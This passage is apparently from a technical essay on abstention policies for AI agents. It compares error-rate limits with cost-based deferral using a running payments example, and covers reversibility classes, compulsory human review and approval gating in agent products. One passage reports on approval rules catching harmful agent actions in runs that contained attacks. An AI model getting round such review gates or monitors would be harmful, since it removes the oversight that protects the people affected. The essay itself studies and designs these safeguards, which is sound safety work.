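It is less suitable when the model keeps changing. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital whose contract allows no more than 5% of the answers its assistant releases to fail an automatic check. The hospital updates the model every week, and the limit applies at every moment, so a bad first month would breach the contract even if the yearly average were below 5%. Their method keeps a running score of the evidence for each threshold and uses the most permissive threshold with enough evidence. In their tests, it was the only one of ten methods that always stayed within its error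 bound without refusing to answer altogether. However, the bound starts above 5% and shrinks towards it as the assistant releases more answers. The method also needs an automatic check on every answer, and its guarantee covers only faults that the check can detect.

### How often the agent must defer

A target can be out of reach however well the designer calibrates. Suppose an agent would get a share μ of all cases wrong if it always acted, and the target for acted-on cases is α. Let d be the share it defers. The errors on acted-on cases can make up at most α × (1 − d) of all cases, and the errors among deferred cases at most d, which would mean that every deferred case was an error. Together they must account for all the errors:

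μ ≤ α(1 − d) + d, so d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In the example, μ is 5.4% and α is 2%, so the agent must defer at least 3.4/98, or about 3.5%, of payments. It could reach this minimum only if the 35 payments it deferred were all wrong. With the error probabilities in the table, the fewest it can defer is 113, which are bands D and E and 13 payments from band C. The other 78 deferrals are needed because the agent doesn't know which risky payments are wrong. For an all-cases target, the minimum is μ − α, or 3.4%, because each deferral removes at most one error.

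*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this minimum to explain why so many attempts at calibration fail. Kotte tested six open language models on eight datasets, with tasks such as finding names in a text, answering factual questions and extracting data into a fixed format. Combining each model and dataset with several confidence scores and targets gave 716 configurations. With targets of 20% or less, the simplest statistical test approved a threshold in 51 of them (7%). A test that accounts for how much the losses vary approved 72, and one based on a sequence of imaginary bets approved 80 (11%). Every approved threshold met its target on the test data.

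Better statistics could help few of the remaining configurations, because the models made too many errors. On the question-answering tasks, the average error rate was 62%. At that rate, any method with a 10% target would have to defer at least 58% of the questions, even if it ranked right and wrong answers perfectly. A better model helps more. On one name-finding task, the minimum deferral rate was 36% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 16% for one with 72 billion. Kotte therefore recommends measuring the base error rate before spending time on calibration, to see how much deferral the target would require.

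He also calibrated models on one dataset and used them on a different one, with a target error rate of 10%. They missed the target in 14 of 16 trials. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better, although this had worked well when the data changed gradually. The models got at least 40% of cases wrong on the new datasets, so they would have had to defer at least a third of the cases to meet the target.

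A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 trials, because it let the model answer only when the evidence showed it was safe. The monitor needs feedback on whether the answers were right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that without this feedback, no method that ever lets the model answer can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes in the data. When an agent defers to a person, the reviewer's verdicts can supply some of this feedback, but the company still has to find the errors among the payments the agent made by itself.

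### Why fix the error rate?

The most obvious attraction, which Franc and colleagues mention, is that the designer doesn't have to set a cost for deferrals. An outsider can also check whether the agent stays within the limit. An auditor who draws 149 of the agent's payments at random and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% are wrong. If the true rate is 1.1%, a sample that small will usually contain an error or two, so in practice the auditor would need several hundred payments. But the audit requires no access to the model and no agreement about what an error costs. By contrast, if a company says its agent treats one wrong payment as being as costly as 20 reviews, a customer can't confirm this by looking at the payments. An error rate is therefore a natural term in a contract, as in Khosravi and Huo's hospital example.

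The third advantage is that the guarantee holds even when the agent's probabilities are wrong. Under Chow's rule, an overconfident agent makes payments that it should defer. A designer who calibrates to an error rate will still count 10 wrong payments in band C, whatever probability the agent gives them, and will choose the same bands as before. The result would be the same if the agent labelled its bands with letters instead of probabilities.

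A model's stated confidence can be far from its accuracy. In Kotte's tests, the models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Thresholds chosen by rule of thumb missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

The same calibration set could be used to correct the probabilities, and Chow's cost-based threshold would then work too. But the correction has to be accurate near the threshold, and if it isn't, the cost-based rule offers no comparable guarantee. Both approaches also need estimates that separate risky cases from safe ones. Without them, the agent in the example could meet a 2% target only by deferring every case. The error-rate guarantee also depends on correct labels in the calibration set, since an unnoticed error counts as a success.

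### Where the target comes from

A designer who replaces an uncertain error cost with an arbitrary target, such as 2% rather than 1% or 5%, is still guessing. This objection is serious because any target implies a cost for an error, even if the designer hasn't thought about it.

Designers sometimes have a good basis for choosing the error rate. A law or a contract may set a limit that they have to meet. They can also use the record of the people who did the work before. If a company's clerks got 2% of payments wrong for years and customers accepted this, an agent with the same error rate is at least no worse on that measure. Pietraszek similarly states the limit as an improvement on a known starting point. Such comparisons can mislead, because an agent may make fewer mistakes than a clerk but more expensive ones, and a rate that is tolerable for small invoices may not be for large ones.

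Another risk is that the designer will choose whatever target the agent can meet. In Kotte's tests, almost no threshold passed at a 10% target except on data extraction. At 40%, between 13% and 28% of the configurations passed, depending on the task. Kotte considers such targets realistic for sorting cases when the alternative is no guarantee. That may be right for a first pass that a person will check, but a company under pressure to launch could keep raising its target until something passed. It should therefore write down the target and the reason for it before seeing the calibration results.

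Meeting an error target also doesn't show that the agent is worth running. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, note that a system can easily achieve a low error rate by accepting very few cases. Their method jointly tests whether selective risk is below a limit, whether coverage is above a minimum, and how large the net benefit is after subtracting a cost for each abstention. The designer must supply that cost and the value of each case the system handles. The first two tests need neither figure, so a company that can't estimate the cost of a deferral could still require, for instance, that the agent handle at least 70% of payments and get no more than 2% of those wrong.

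## What a target error rate says about the price of an error

A company can set a 2% limit on wrong payments without deciding what a wrong payment costs. But the limit leads to a threshold, and Chow's rule would give the same threshold at some error cost. That cost is the implied price of an error. In the running example, limiting selective risk to 2% implies that a wrong payment is as bad as 10 reviews, half the figure the company gave.

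### Three problems, one form of solution

The conversion relies on a theorem by Franc and colleagues. They proved that the best policy can take the same form whether the designer states the costs, limits selective risk (Pietraszek's bounded-improvement model) or sets a minimum coverage (his bounded-abstention model). The agent finds the action with the lowest expected loss, called the conditional risk. It takes that action if the conditional risk is below a cut-off, defers if it is above, and acts with a fixed probability if the two are equal. When all errors are equally costly, the conditional risk is the error probability. Franc and Prusa had proved earlier, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, that stating costs and limiting selective risk lead to the same solutions.

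The choice of problem therefore affects when the agent withholds an action, but not which action it proposes. The result about cut-offs also holds when the agent's proposals aren't the best possible, as long as the designer uses the risk of those proposals. It therefore applies to a company that buys a model and can't retrain it.

The solution must be a cut-off on the chance of error. Suppose a policy defers a payment with a 3% chance of error and makes one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.07 without changing the number of reviews. This improves the policy in the cost-based and bounded-abstention problems, and in the bounded-improvement problem it lets the agent make more payments within the target error rate. A best policy has no such swaps left to make, so every payment it makes must be at least as safe as every payment it defers.

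### Replacing a limit with a fee

The swap doesn't show where the cut-off falls. A Lagrange multiplier does. It is a fee that takes the place of a limit.

Suppose the company will accept 20 expected errors in its 1,000 payments, or 2% of all cases, and wants as few reviews as possible. Instead of forbidding a twenty-first error, it charges the agent a fee of λ reviews for each error and asks it to minimize

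reviews + λ × expected errors.

The agent can now apply Chow's rule to each payment separately, using the fee as the error cost. It should act when the error probability is below 1/λ.

The company then looks for the fee at which the agent makes exactly 20 errors. With a fee between 4 and 10 reviews, the agent acts on bands A to C and makes 19 errors. With a fee just below 4, it also acts on all of band D and makes 34 errors. At exactly 4, acting and deferring cost the same for every payment in band D, so the agent can make 4 of those 60 payments, chosen at random. It then makes 20 errors and needs 96 reviews.

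No policy with at most 20 errors can have fewer than 96 reviews. At a fee of 4 per error, the lowest possible total is 96 + 4 × 20 = 176, and a policy with fewer reviews and no more errors would have a lower total than that.

The fee also measures what the limit costs the company. If the company allowed one more error, the agent could make four more payments from band D, which would save four reviews.

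Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, apply the method to a cheap language model that can pass questions to an expensive one. They minimize running costs while capping the error rate. The cheap model should answer a question itself if its error probability exceeds the expensive model's by no more than the extra running cost divided by the multiplier. This is the rule for reviewers who make mistakes, with the multiplier as the error cost. The designer finds the multiplier by raising it until the error rate falls to the cap. Statisticians use the same technique to limit false positives in a hypothesis test.

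### Converting a limit on selective risk

When the limit applies to the payments the agent makes, each of those payments also raises the number of errors allowed. Bands A and B contain 800 payments, so a 2% limit allows 16 errors. They account for 9, which leaves room for 7 more. Each payment from band C adds 0.1 expected errors but raises the number allowed by 0.02, so it uses up 0.08 of that room. The agent can therefore make, on average, 7 / 0.08 = 87.5 of the 100 payments in band C. The formula that Franc and colleagues give for cases at the cut-off yields the same answer, with the agent making each payment in band C with probability 7/8.

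These marginal payments have an error probability of 10%. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 10% when an error costs as much as 1 / 10% = 10 reviews, or 50 euros. Making a payment in band C then has the same expected cost as reviewing it, so making 87 of those payments is one of the best policies under the rule.

With this kind of limit, the multiplier differs from the implied price. The multiplier here is 12.5 reviews per error, but the agent gets back 2% of that, or 0.25 reviews, for each payment it makes. Making a payment is therefore worth 1.25 reviews instead of 1, so the implied price is 12.5 / 1.25 = 10 reviews per error.

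Franc and colleagues write the threshold as the target plus an amount that is never negative, which in this case is 8 percentage points. A 2% target therefore can't give a threshold below 2%, whatever the mix of payments, so the implied price of an error can't exceed 50 reviews.

The table shows the conversion for several targets and both denominators.

| Target | Riskiest payments made if the limit covers payments made | Implied price (reviews) | Riskiest payments made if the limit covers all payments | Implied price (reviews) |
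|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 of band B | 33 | 10 of band C | 10 |
| 2% | 87 or 88 of band C | 10 | 4 of band D | 4 |
| 3% | 36 of band D | 4 | 44 of band D | 4 |
| 4% | 9 or 10 of band E | 2 | 12 of band E | 2 |

Raising the error limit from 1% to 2% of payments made cuts the implied price of an error by more than two thirds. A company that writes "2%" without saying what it is a percentage of may mean a price of 10 reviews or 4.

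The company can also convert an error cost into a target error rate. An error cost of 20 reviews gives a selective risk of 9/800, or 1.125%. As long as the mix of payments stays the same, the company could put a 1.125% limit in a contract and get the same decisions as it would using that error cost.

If a company has stated both a target error rate and the cost of an error, converting the target into an implied cost checks whether the two are consistent. Under the 2% limit, the agent makes an average of 87.5 payments from band C. Each has an expected cost of 2 reviews, while deferring it would cost 1. By the company's own figures, this raises the total cost from 380 reviews to about 468. Either the company has overstated the cost of a wrong payment at 20 reviews, or its 2% limit is too loose.

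A designer can also set several limits, each with its own penalty for errors. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) prove this for limits on selective risk and on regret, the part of the risk that a better model could remove. When both limits bind, an avoidable error counts for more than an unavoidable one. An agent under both limits might defer an invoice in an unfamiliar format but pay an ambiguous one with the same error probability, so a cut-off on error probability alone would no longer be the best policy.

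### What the designer has to know

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the true distribution of cases and outcomes. We know it in the example, but a real company has only a sample of past payments, so calibration procedures add a safety margin. A designer who asks for more confidence gets a larger margin and so puts a higher price on errors, perhaps without realizing it. When the company applied Learn-then-Test with a 2% target and 95% confidence, the agent could act on bands A and B. Any error cost from 10 to about 33 reviews leads to that policy, including the company's figure of 20. At 99% confidence, the agent could act only on band A, which corresponds to an error cost between 33 and 200 reviews.

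A company can estimate the implied price of an error for an agent already in use by checking a sample of the riskiest payments the agent makes alone and dividing 1 by the share that are wrong. Using the average error rate for all the payments it makes alone (the selective risk) overstates the price, because most of those payments are far safer than the riskiest ones. Here, a selective risk of 2% gives a price of 50 reviews, five times the true figure.

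Sometimes we can learn very little from a target. With a 6% limit, the agent would make all 1,000 payments, since only 5.4% of them are wrong. We could conclude only that the implied price of an error is at most 2 reviews.

### When the workload changes

A price and a target describe the same policy for a given mix of cases, but if the mix changes, a fixed target can imply a different price. A new client with 200 easy payments brought all of band C within a 2% limit on selective risk. Suppose the client sends 600 instead, which doubles band A to 1,200. Bands A to C now contain 22 errors in 1,500 payments, so the limit also allows about 35 of the 60 payments in band D, each of which has a 25% chance of being wrong. The implied price of an error has fallen from 10 reviews to 4.

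The agent makes about 13 more errors than before, only 3 of them in the new client's payments and the other 10 in payments that a reviewer would previously have checked. The threshold under Chow's rule stays at 5%.

The implied price of an error can also rise. Suppose that, instead of gaining a client, the company moves most of its simplest payments to standing orders, leaving the agent with 100 in band A. To stay within 2%, the agent must defer 50 of the 200 payments in band B. Making one of these payments without review has an expected cost of 0.6 reviews at the stated prices, so each review costs more than it saves. The implied price is now 33 reviews.

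When the target covers all cases, an easier workload can have the opposite effect. In an example equivalent to one by Chen and Li, a model receives 1,000 problems, with error probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under a 2% target, it answers the 200 problems with an error probability below 20% and gets 20 wrong. Then the hardest 500 problems, all of which the model had been deferring, stop arriving. Its answers don't change, but 20 errors are 4% of the remaining 500 cases. To get back to 2%, it has to lower its threshold to about 14% and withhold 59 answers it used to give. The implied price of an error rises from 5 deferrals to about 7. Chen and Li count the price in right answers given up for each wrong one avoided, so by their measure it rises from 4 to about 6.

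The same inconsistency can arise between two offices of one company. Suppose one office has the original 1,000 payments, the other has the 1,600, and each has its own 2% limit. The first defers some payments with a 10% chance of error, while the second makes some with a 25% chance. If the first made 10 more payments from band C and the second deferred 4 more from band D, the expected number of errors would stay the same and the company would save 6 reviews. Charalampakos and colleagues prove the general result for a model with a separate threshold for each type of answer. Under a single overall cap, the best thresholds are all set at the same excess error over the expensive model, so every type of answer has the same price of error.

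### What to hold fixed

People who prefer a target can reply that someone outside the company may need to limit errors, whatever they cost. A regulator may set a maximum error rate, an insurer may have set its premiums by assuming a certain number of claims, and the staff who correct mistakes can handle only so many. Chow's rule doesn't guarantee that errors will stay within any of these limits. After the move to standing orders, an agent that acts on bands A and B has a selective risk of 2.2%, so a customer promised 2% would have grounds to complain.

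The error rate also matters to the people who rely on the agent's output. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) suggests that a doctor could use selective risk to tell a patient how likely a misclassification is. But this rate is an average, which can mislead an individual. After band A doubles, a supplier whose payment is in band D faces a 25% chance of error under a 2% limit.

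These needs require different limits, and the same change in workload affects each limit differently. The table shows the effect of doubling band A from 600 to 1,200.

| What the company holds fixed | Agent acts on, before | Agent acts on, after | Expected errors | Implied price (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error cost of 20 reviews | A and B | A and B | 9, then 12 | 20, then 20 |
| 2% of payments made | A, B and 87 or 88 of C | A to C and 35 of D | 18, then 31 | 10, then 4 |
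| 2% of all payments | A to C and 4 of D | A to C and 40 of D | 20, then 32 | 4, then 4 |
| 18 errors in total | A, B and 90 of C | A, B and 60 of C | 18, then 18 | 10, then 10 |
| 100 reviews in total | A to C | A to C | 19, then 22 | 4 to 10 both times |

An insurer worried about the total number of claims should prefer a cap on the total to a 2% rate, under which the number of errors rises from 18 to 31. The cap makes the agent more cautious as the work grows, while the 2% limit on payments made makes it less cautious. For a review team that can check only 100 payments, the natural limit is on the number of reviews. Shekhar and colleagues limit reviews to a share of cases, which would let the number of reviews grow with the workload.

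Some changes in the implied price are justified. If the staff can correct only 18 wrong payments, the nineteenth may stay uncorrected for months and cost far more than 20 reviews, and a price of 20 would then be too low. The fall from 10 reviews to 4 is harder to defend, because the new client's easy payments don't make a wrong payment in band D less harmful.

A company can also have a fixed threshold and a guaranteed error rate if it accepts a higher total cost. Chen and Li show that setting the price of an error high enough keeps the error rate within a target for any mix of cases, provided that the model's probabilities are right. For a 2% target, that price is 50 reviews, which puts the threshold at 2%. In the original example, the agent would then act only on band A, at a total cost of 460 reviews instead of 380.

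The company could instead set a separate limit for each band. With a 5% limit on every band, the agent acts on A and B and defers the rest, as it does under Chow's rule. As the bands get narrower, a limit on each band's average error rate gets closer to a limit on each payment's chance of error. The two approaches differ in whether many safe payments can make up for a few risky ones.

The dispute is therefore about which quantity should stay fixed when the workload changes, and whoever chooses it should have to justify the choice. If the company keeps its 2% limit after taking on the new client, it should explain why it would once have done 10 reviews to prevent a wrong payment and will now do only 4. If it remains willing to do up to 20 reviews to prevent a wrong payment, it has to defend that figure and should warn its insurer and customers that the error rate will vary with the mix of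 payments.

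## The case for using both: limits for grave errors, costs for the rest

A company can use different abstention rules for different actions its agent takes. Under the combined view, the designer sorts actions by how bad their worst plausible error would be and whether anyone could undo it. The most serious class gets a strict error-rate limit or compulsory review, and Chow's rule applies within each of the other classes.

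The cost of an error is easier to estimate when the action can be reversed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that AI models write and test, calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". If the company can recall a wrong payment, the loss is some phone calls and a delay, both of which it can estimate. The loss from a payment it can't recall is much harder to bound, so the company has no reliable figure to use in Chow's rule.

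### Sorting actions into classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of agent action. The last column applies them to the company in the running example.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | Looking up an invoice |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Editing a draft in the company's own ledger |
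| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Paying a supplier who returns mistaken payments |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Paying an account that only a court order could reach |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would suffice | Never act alone | Sending payroll data to a stranger |

Chow's rule fits R2 best because the cost of correcting an error there is known and limited. The classes don't measure severity, so the designer must judge it separately. An action the company can compensate for may still do serious harm before it does so.

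How much review this approach requires depends largely on how broadly the gravest class is defined. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes and labels the entire class of moving funds irreversible. If our company required review of every action in that class, it would review all 1,000 payments and save no work. It needs a narrower class, such as payments that its bank has no procedure for recalling.

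### Twenty payments that nobody can recall

Suppose 20 of the 600 payments in band A are irreversible, and an error on one of them costs 5,000 euros, as much as 1,000 reviews. An error on any other payment still costs as much as 20 reviews.

A 2% limit on the error rate among payments made lets the agent make all 20. They are in the safest band, so an agent using only error probability would defer them last. With case-specific costs, the threshold for these payments is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Their error probability is 0.5%, so the agent defers all of them. The 20 reviews cost 20 in total and, if the reviewer catches every error, save an average of 20 × 0.5% × 1,000 = 100.

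A rule that a person must review every irreversible payment gives the same result without needing the figure of 1,000. The company only has to believe that a wrong payment of this kind costs more than 200 reviews, because above that level, an error probability of 0.5% makes the expected cost of acting higher than the cost of a review.

| Policy | Irreversible payments made | Reviews | Expected cost of errors | Total cost |
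|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% limit on payments made | 20 | 112.5 | 453 | 565.5 |
| Error cost of 20 for every payment | 20 | 200 | 278 | 478 |
| Case-specific error costs | 0 | 220 | 178 | 398 |
| Compulsory review of irreversible payments, error cost of 20 for the rest | 0 | 220 | 178 | 398 |

Another advantage of compulsory review over case-specific costs is that it doesn't rely on the agent's confidence. If the agent put its chance of error on the 20 payments at 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the cost-based rule would let it make them all. Lin and colleagues describe a similar safeguard, capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations from an agent in advance. They suggest that a coarse but reliable tier may limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are inaccurate.

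The company could instead calibrate a separate error-rate target for the irreversible payments, but to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of them are wrong, it would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors. Since only 20 in every 1,000 payments are irreversible, collecting that many would take about 150,000 payments.

A compulsory review is worth its cost only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Suppose the reviewer can stop a payment but can't change it, and seldom stops a correct one. The 20 reviews are then worth their cost if they stop at least a fifth of the wrong payments. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would be too few, but the automated check would easily stop enough. The reviewer should also be limited to vetoing the agent's decision, because a person who errs on 2% of payments would do worse here than the agent if they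 made the decision themselves.

### One limit for each class

We can write the combined policy as a single optimization problem. The designer minimizes

expected cost of errors + cost of deferrals

subject to

expected errors in class k ≤ Mₖ, for each class k.

Here Mₖ is the largest number of errors the designer will accept in class k. If Mₖ is zero, the agent must defer every payment in the class that has any chance of being wrong, so in practice every payment in the class must be reviewed. If the designer sets no limit, the agent applies only Chow's rule to the class.

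As with a single limit, the designer can replace each one with a fee, λₖ, for every error in that class. The agent should then act when

p × (L + λₖ) < c, or equivalently p < c / (L + λₖ).

If errors in a class would stay below the limit anyway, the penalty λₖ is zero and the threshold is Chow's c / L. If the limit binds, the effective loss from an error in that class is L + λₖ.

Suppose 100 of the company's recoverable payments go overseas, 80 in band A and 20 in band B. The company puts the cost of an error at 20 reviews, but its bank has complained about mistakes, so the company also caps expected errors on these payments at 0.7. Under Chow's rule alone, the agent would make all 100 payments, with 1 expected error. Under the cap, it makes all 80 in band A but only 10 in band B. This lowers the threshold from 5% to 3%, the error rate in band B. The implied cost of an error rises from 20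 reviews to about 33, and the difference of 13 is the fee.

The ten extra deferrals require 10 more reviews and prevent 0.3 errors, which the company values at 6 reviews. The cap therefore raises the total cost per 1,000 payments from 398 reviews to 402. The company can now decide whether satisfying the bank is worth that increase.

A limit can also apply to actions themselves, whether or not they turn out to be errors. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0, for a database query, to 1, for an action such as transmitting a weapons release authorization. The agent keeps a running total and must stop for human re-authorization when the total reaches the budget. The budget guards against many small irreversible steps that would each pass a case-by-case threshold but could together cause serious harm.

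### The precedent in safety engineering

Engineers have long set stricter failure limits for graver hazards. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of tolerable failure rates. The ranges differ between functions that operate at most once a year and those that operate more often or continuously.

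| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed (at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

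According to the workplace safety encyclopaedia of the ILO, the UN's labour agency, engineers first analyse the equipment's hazards and risks, then use that analysis to define the safety functions it needs and the target level. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers several quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing a level, and which one to use depends on the industry and the circumstances.

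One method is a risk graph, a kind of decision tree. Engineers choose a level by judging how severe an accident would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, whether they could escape, and how often the accident would happen without protection. Another method, layer of protection analysis, calculates the level from accident rates. If a tank would rupture once in 20 years despite its other safeguards, and the operator will tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to close, which corresponds to level 2.

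Part 5 also gives an example that combines limits and costs. It sorts accident risks into four classes by frequency and consequence. The worst class is intolerable. In the two middle classes, the operator may accept a risk if reducing it further would cost too much for the improvement, and the test is stricter for the more serious of the two. The lowest class is negligible.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of thousands of similar valves, but a company has no such records for a newly updated model. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing practices, which become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels, and doesn't rely on a measured failure rate. A company can still sort hazards the way the standard does, but it has reason not to assume that anyone can certify an agent to 1 error in 10,000.

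### Approval by type of action in agent products

Developers of agents already require approval for some types of action, however confident the model is. OpenAI's guide for agents that operate a browser or desktop has three levels of user involvement. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction, changes account permissions or sends a message to a third party. Permission in the user's original request can be enough for uploading or renaming files and logging in to a site.

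Google's documentation for its Gemini models lists seven categories of restricted action, including payments, outgoing messages, new accounts and legal agreements. Developers can switch off some of these restrictions, although the model may still ask for confirmation. Under Google's sample instructions, the agent fills in the whole form and stops just before the final, irreversible click. This makes the review easier, because the person only has to check a completed form.

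In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The system checks actions in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation. It generally applies the user's own rules first, then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the second model. By default, the second model blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action, but the permission normally covers that action only once.

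OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines fixed rules with a graded judgement of risk. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool's maker has labelled it destructive. A company can have a reviewing agent handle approval requests. That reviewer may approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, may approve high-risk ones only with sufficient authorization from the user, and refuses critical ones.

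These products apply the first half of the combined view, limits for grave errors. For other actions, they rely on the user's rules or a reviewing model's judgement rather than a stated error cost. Their classes of action are also coarse, so under OpenAI's guide a 3-euro purchase needs the same confirmation as a 3,000-euro one.

Requiring approval for a narrower class of actions means fewer interruptions but may let more harmful actions through. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different approval rules would have paused them. A rule that covered only high-severity actions would have paused the 1,209 attack-free runs 1,087 times, but it caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions in the runs with an attack. Their own rule, which treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read any, caught all 29 but would have paused the attack-free runs 1,904 times.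 It caught 11 of the 29 only because it counts an ordinary visit to a web page as a possible leak.

### Are the classes costs in disguise?

A defender of Chow's rule can object that nobody can draw these boundaries without estimating costs. Requiring a review of payments with a 0.5% chance of error implies that a mistake costs at least 200 times as much as a review. Letting the agent make payments in band B implies that a mistake there costs at most about 33 times as much. The company has made a cost judgement and hidden it in a list of action types, where a finance director is less likely to question it.

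The boundary does imply a cost, but setting it requires much less precision than setting a threshold. The company has to decide whether a wrong irreversible payment costs more or less than 200 reviews, but it doesn't need to know whether the payment costs as much as 1,000 reviews or 50,000. If losses are heavy-tailed, the company may never have a reliable average loss to put into Chow's formula. An auditor can also check from the payment records that the agent made no irreversible payments alone, without seeing the agent's probabilities.

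To answer the charge of concealment, the company should publish the rule together with the implied number of reviews per wrong payment prevented in each class. In our example, that is 200 for irreversible payments, 33 for overseas payments and up to 20 for the rest. People who disagree about the boundaries could then argue about specific figures.

Sorting actions into classes is difficult, however. Sufi reviewed 148 of the class labels that he and Waghmare had drafted for agent tools. In most cases, he approved a rating that an AI system suggested. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and 6 lower. One reviewer with AI help can't establish how accurate the labels are, but the disagreements arose from real ambiguities, such as whether an outsider might already have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it.

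The same action can also be reversible in one setting and not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved plain-text draft and reopened it, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In another test, restoring the saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased a later change by someone else. A designer who labels an action reversible should therefore test the recovery procedure under realistic conditions.

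### The price just inside the limit

A second objection is that compulsory review puts no limit on how many reviews the company does to prevent one error. Suppose the company adopts a better agent that gets only 0.01% of irreversible payments wrong. It would then do 10,000 reviews to prevent one error, ten times as many as it says the error is worth. At 0.001%, it would do 100,000. A payment that the bank can only just recall falls outside the class, so the company would do at most 20 reviews to prevent an error there, even though the payment is nearly identical to an irreversible one.

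The company could make the boundary less strict by exempting irreversible payments with a very low error probability, but it would then rely again on the agent's confidence, which compulsory review was meant to avoid. It could also add intermediate classes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that overly coarse classes block safe actions, while overly fine ones are a burden to maintain.

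A better reply is to review the boundaries regularly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of setting its autonomy once. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly advises Codex users to adjust the boundary first if too many routine actions need review, rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them.

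Compulsory review produces much of the data for this decision, because the reviewer sees every payment the agent would have made. Suppose a company estimates that one error loses as much money as 1,000 reviews cost. If reviewers find 5 errors in 1,000 payments, the company is doing 200 reviews per error and should continue. If they find none, it should still continue, because the true error rate could be as high as 0.3%, or one error in about 330 reviews. It would need about 3,000 reviews without an error to say with 95% confidence that the reviews cost more than they save. It would also need to know that the reviewers hadn't missed any errors, and it should start counting again when it changes the model.

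## The same dispute in statistics and drug approval

Statisticians were arguing about whether to limit error rates or weigh the costs of errors before machines could abstain. In drug approval, a regulator who approves a drug that doesn't work exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, and one who rejects a drug that works denies them a treatment. Regulators usually limit the rate of the first mistake, but their critics want them to weigh the costs of both.

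### Capping one error and minimizing the other

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the theory behind the usual practice. A test compares a null hypothesis, for example that a drug has no effect, with an alternative, for example that it improves on a placebo by a given amount. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. In their scheme, the investigator first fixes the largest acceptable Type I error rate, called the significance level or α, and then picks the test with the lowest Type II error rate within that limit. The power of a test is one minus its Type II error rate.

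Neyman and Pearson's lemma identifies the best test when each hypothesis assigns a definite probability to every possible result. Let f₀(x) be the probability of result x under the null hypothesis and f₁(x) its probability under the alternative. The best test rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is high enough:

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > κ,

where the investigator chooses κ so that the Type I rate equals α. If some results fall exactly at κ, the test rejects a fixed share of them at random. The lemma works because every result that leads to rejection uses up some of the allowed Type I rate, f₀(x), and adds some power, f₁(x). Taking the results with the highest ratio first buys the most power for the allowance.

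We can run the same test on the company's payments, using each payment's band as the evidence. The null hypothesis is that the payment is wrong, and rejecting that hypothesis means making the payment. A Type I error is making a wrong payment, and a Type II error is deferring a correct one.

| Band | Share of the 946 correct payments | Share of the 54 wrong payments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
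| A | 63.1% | 5.6% | 11.4 |
| B | 20.5% | 11.1% | 1.85 |
| C | 9.5% | 18.5% | 0.51 |
| D | 4.8% | 27.8% | 0.17 |
| E | 2.1% | 37.0% | 0.06 |

Suppose the company allows the agent to make at most 20% of the 54 wrong payments, or 10.8. The agent should make every payment in bands A and B, which include 9 wrong ones, and 18 of the 100 payments in band C, chosen at random, which add 1.8 more on average. It then makes 85% of the correct payments, the most that any policy using only the bands can make within the limit.

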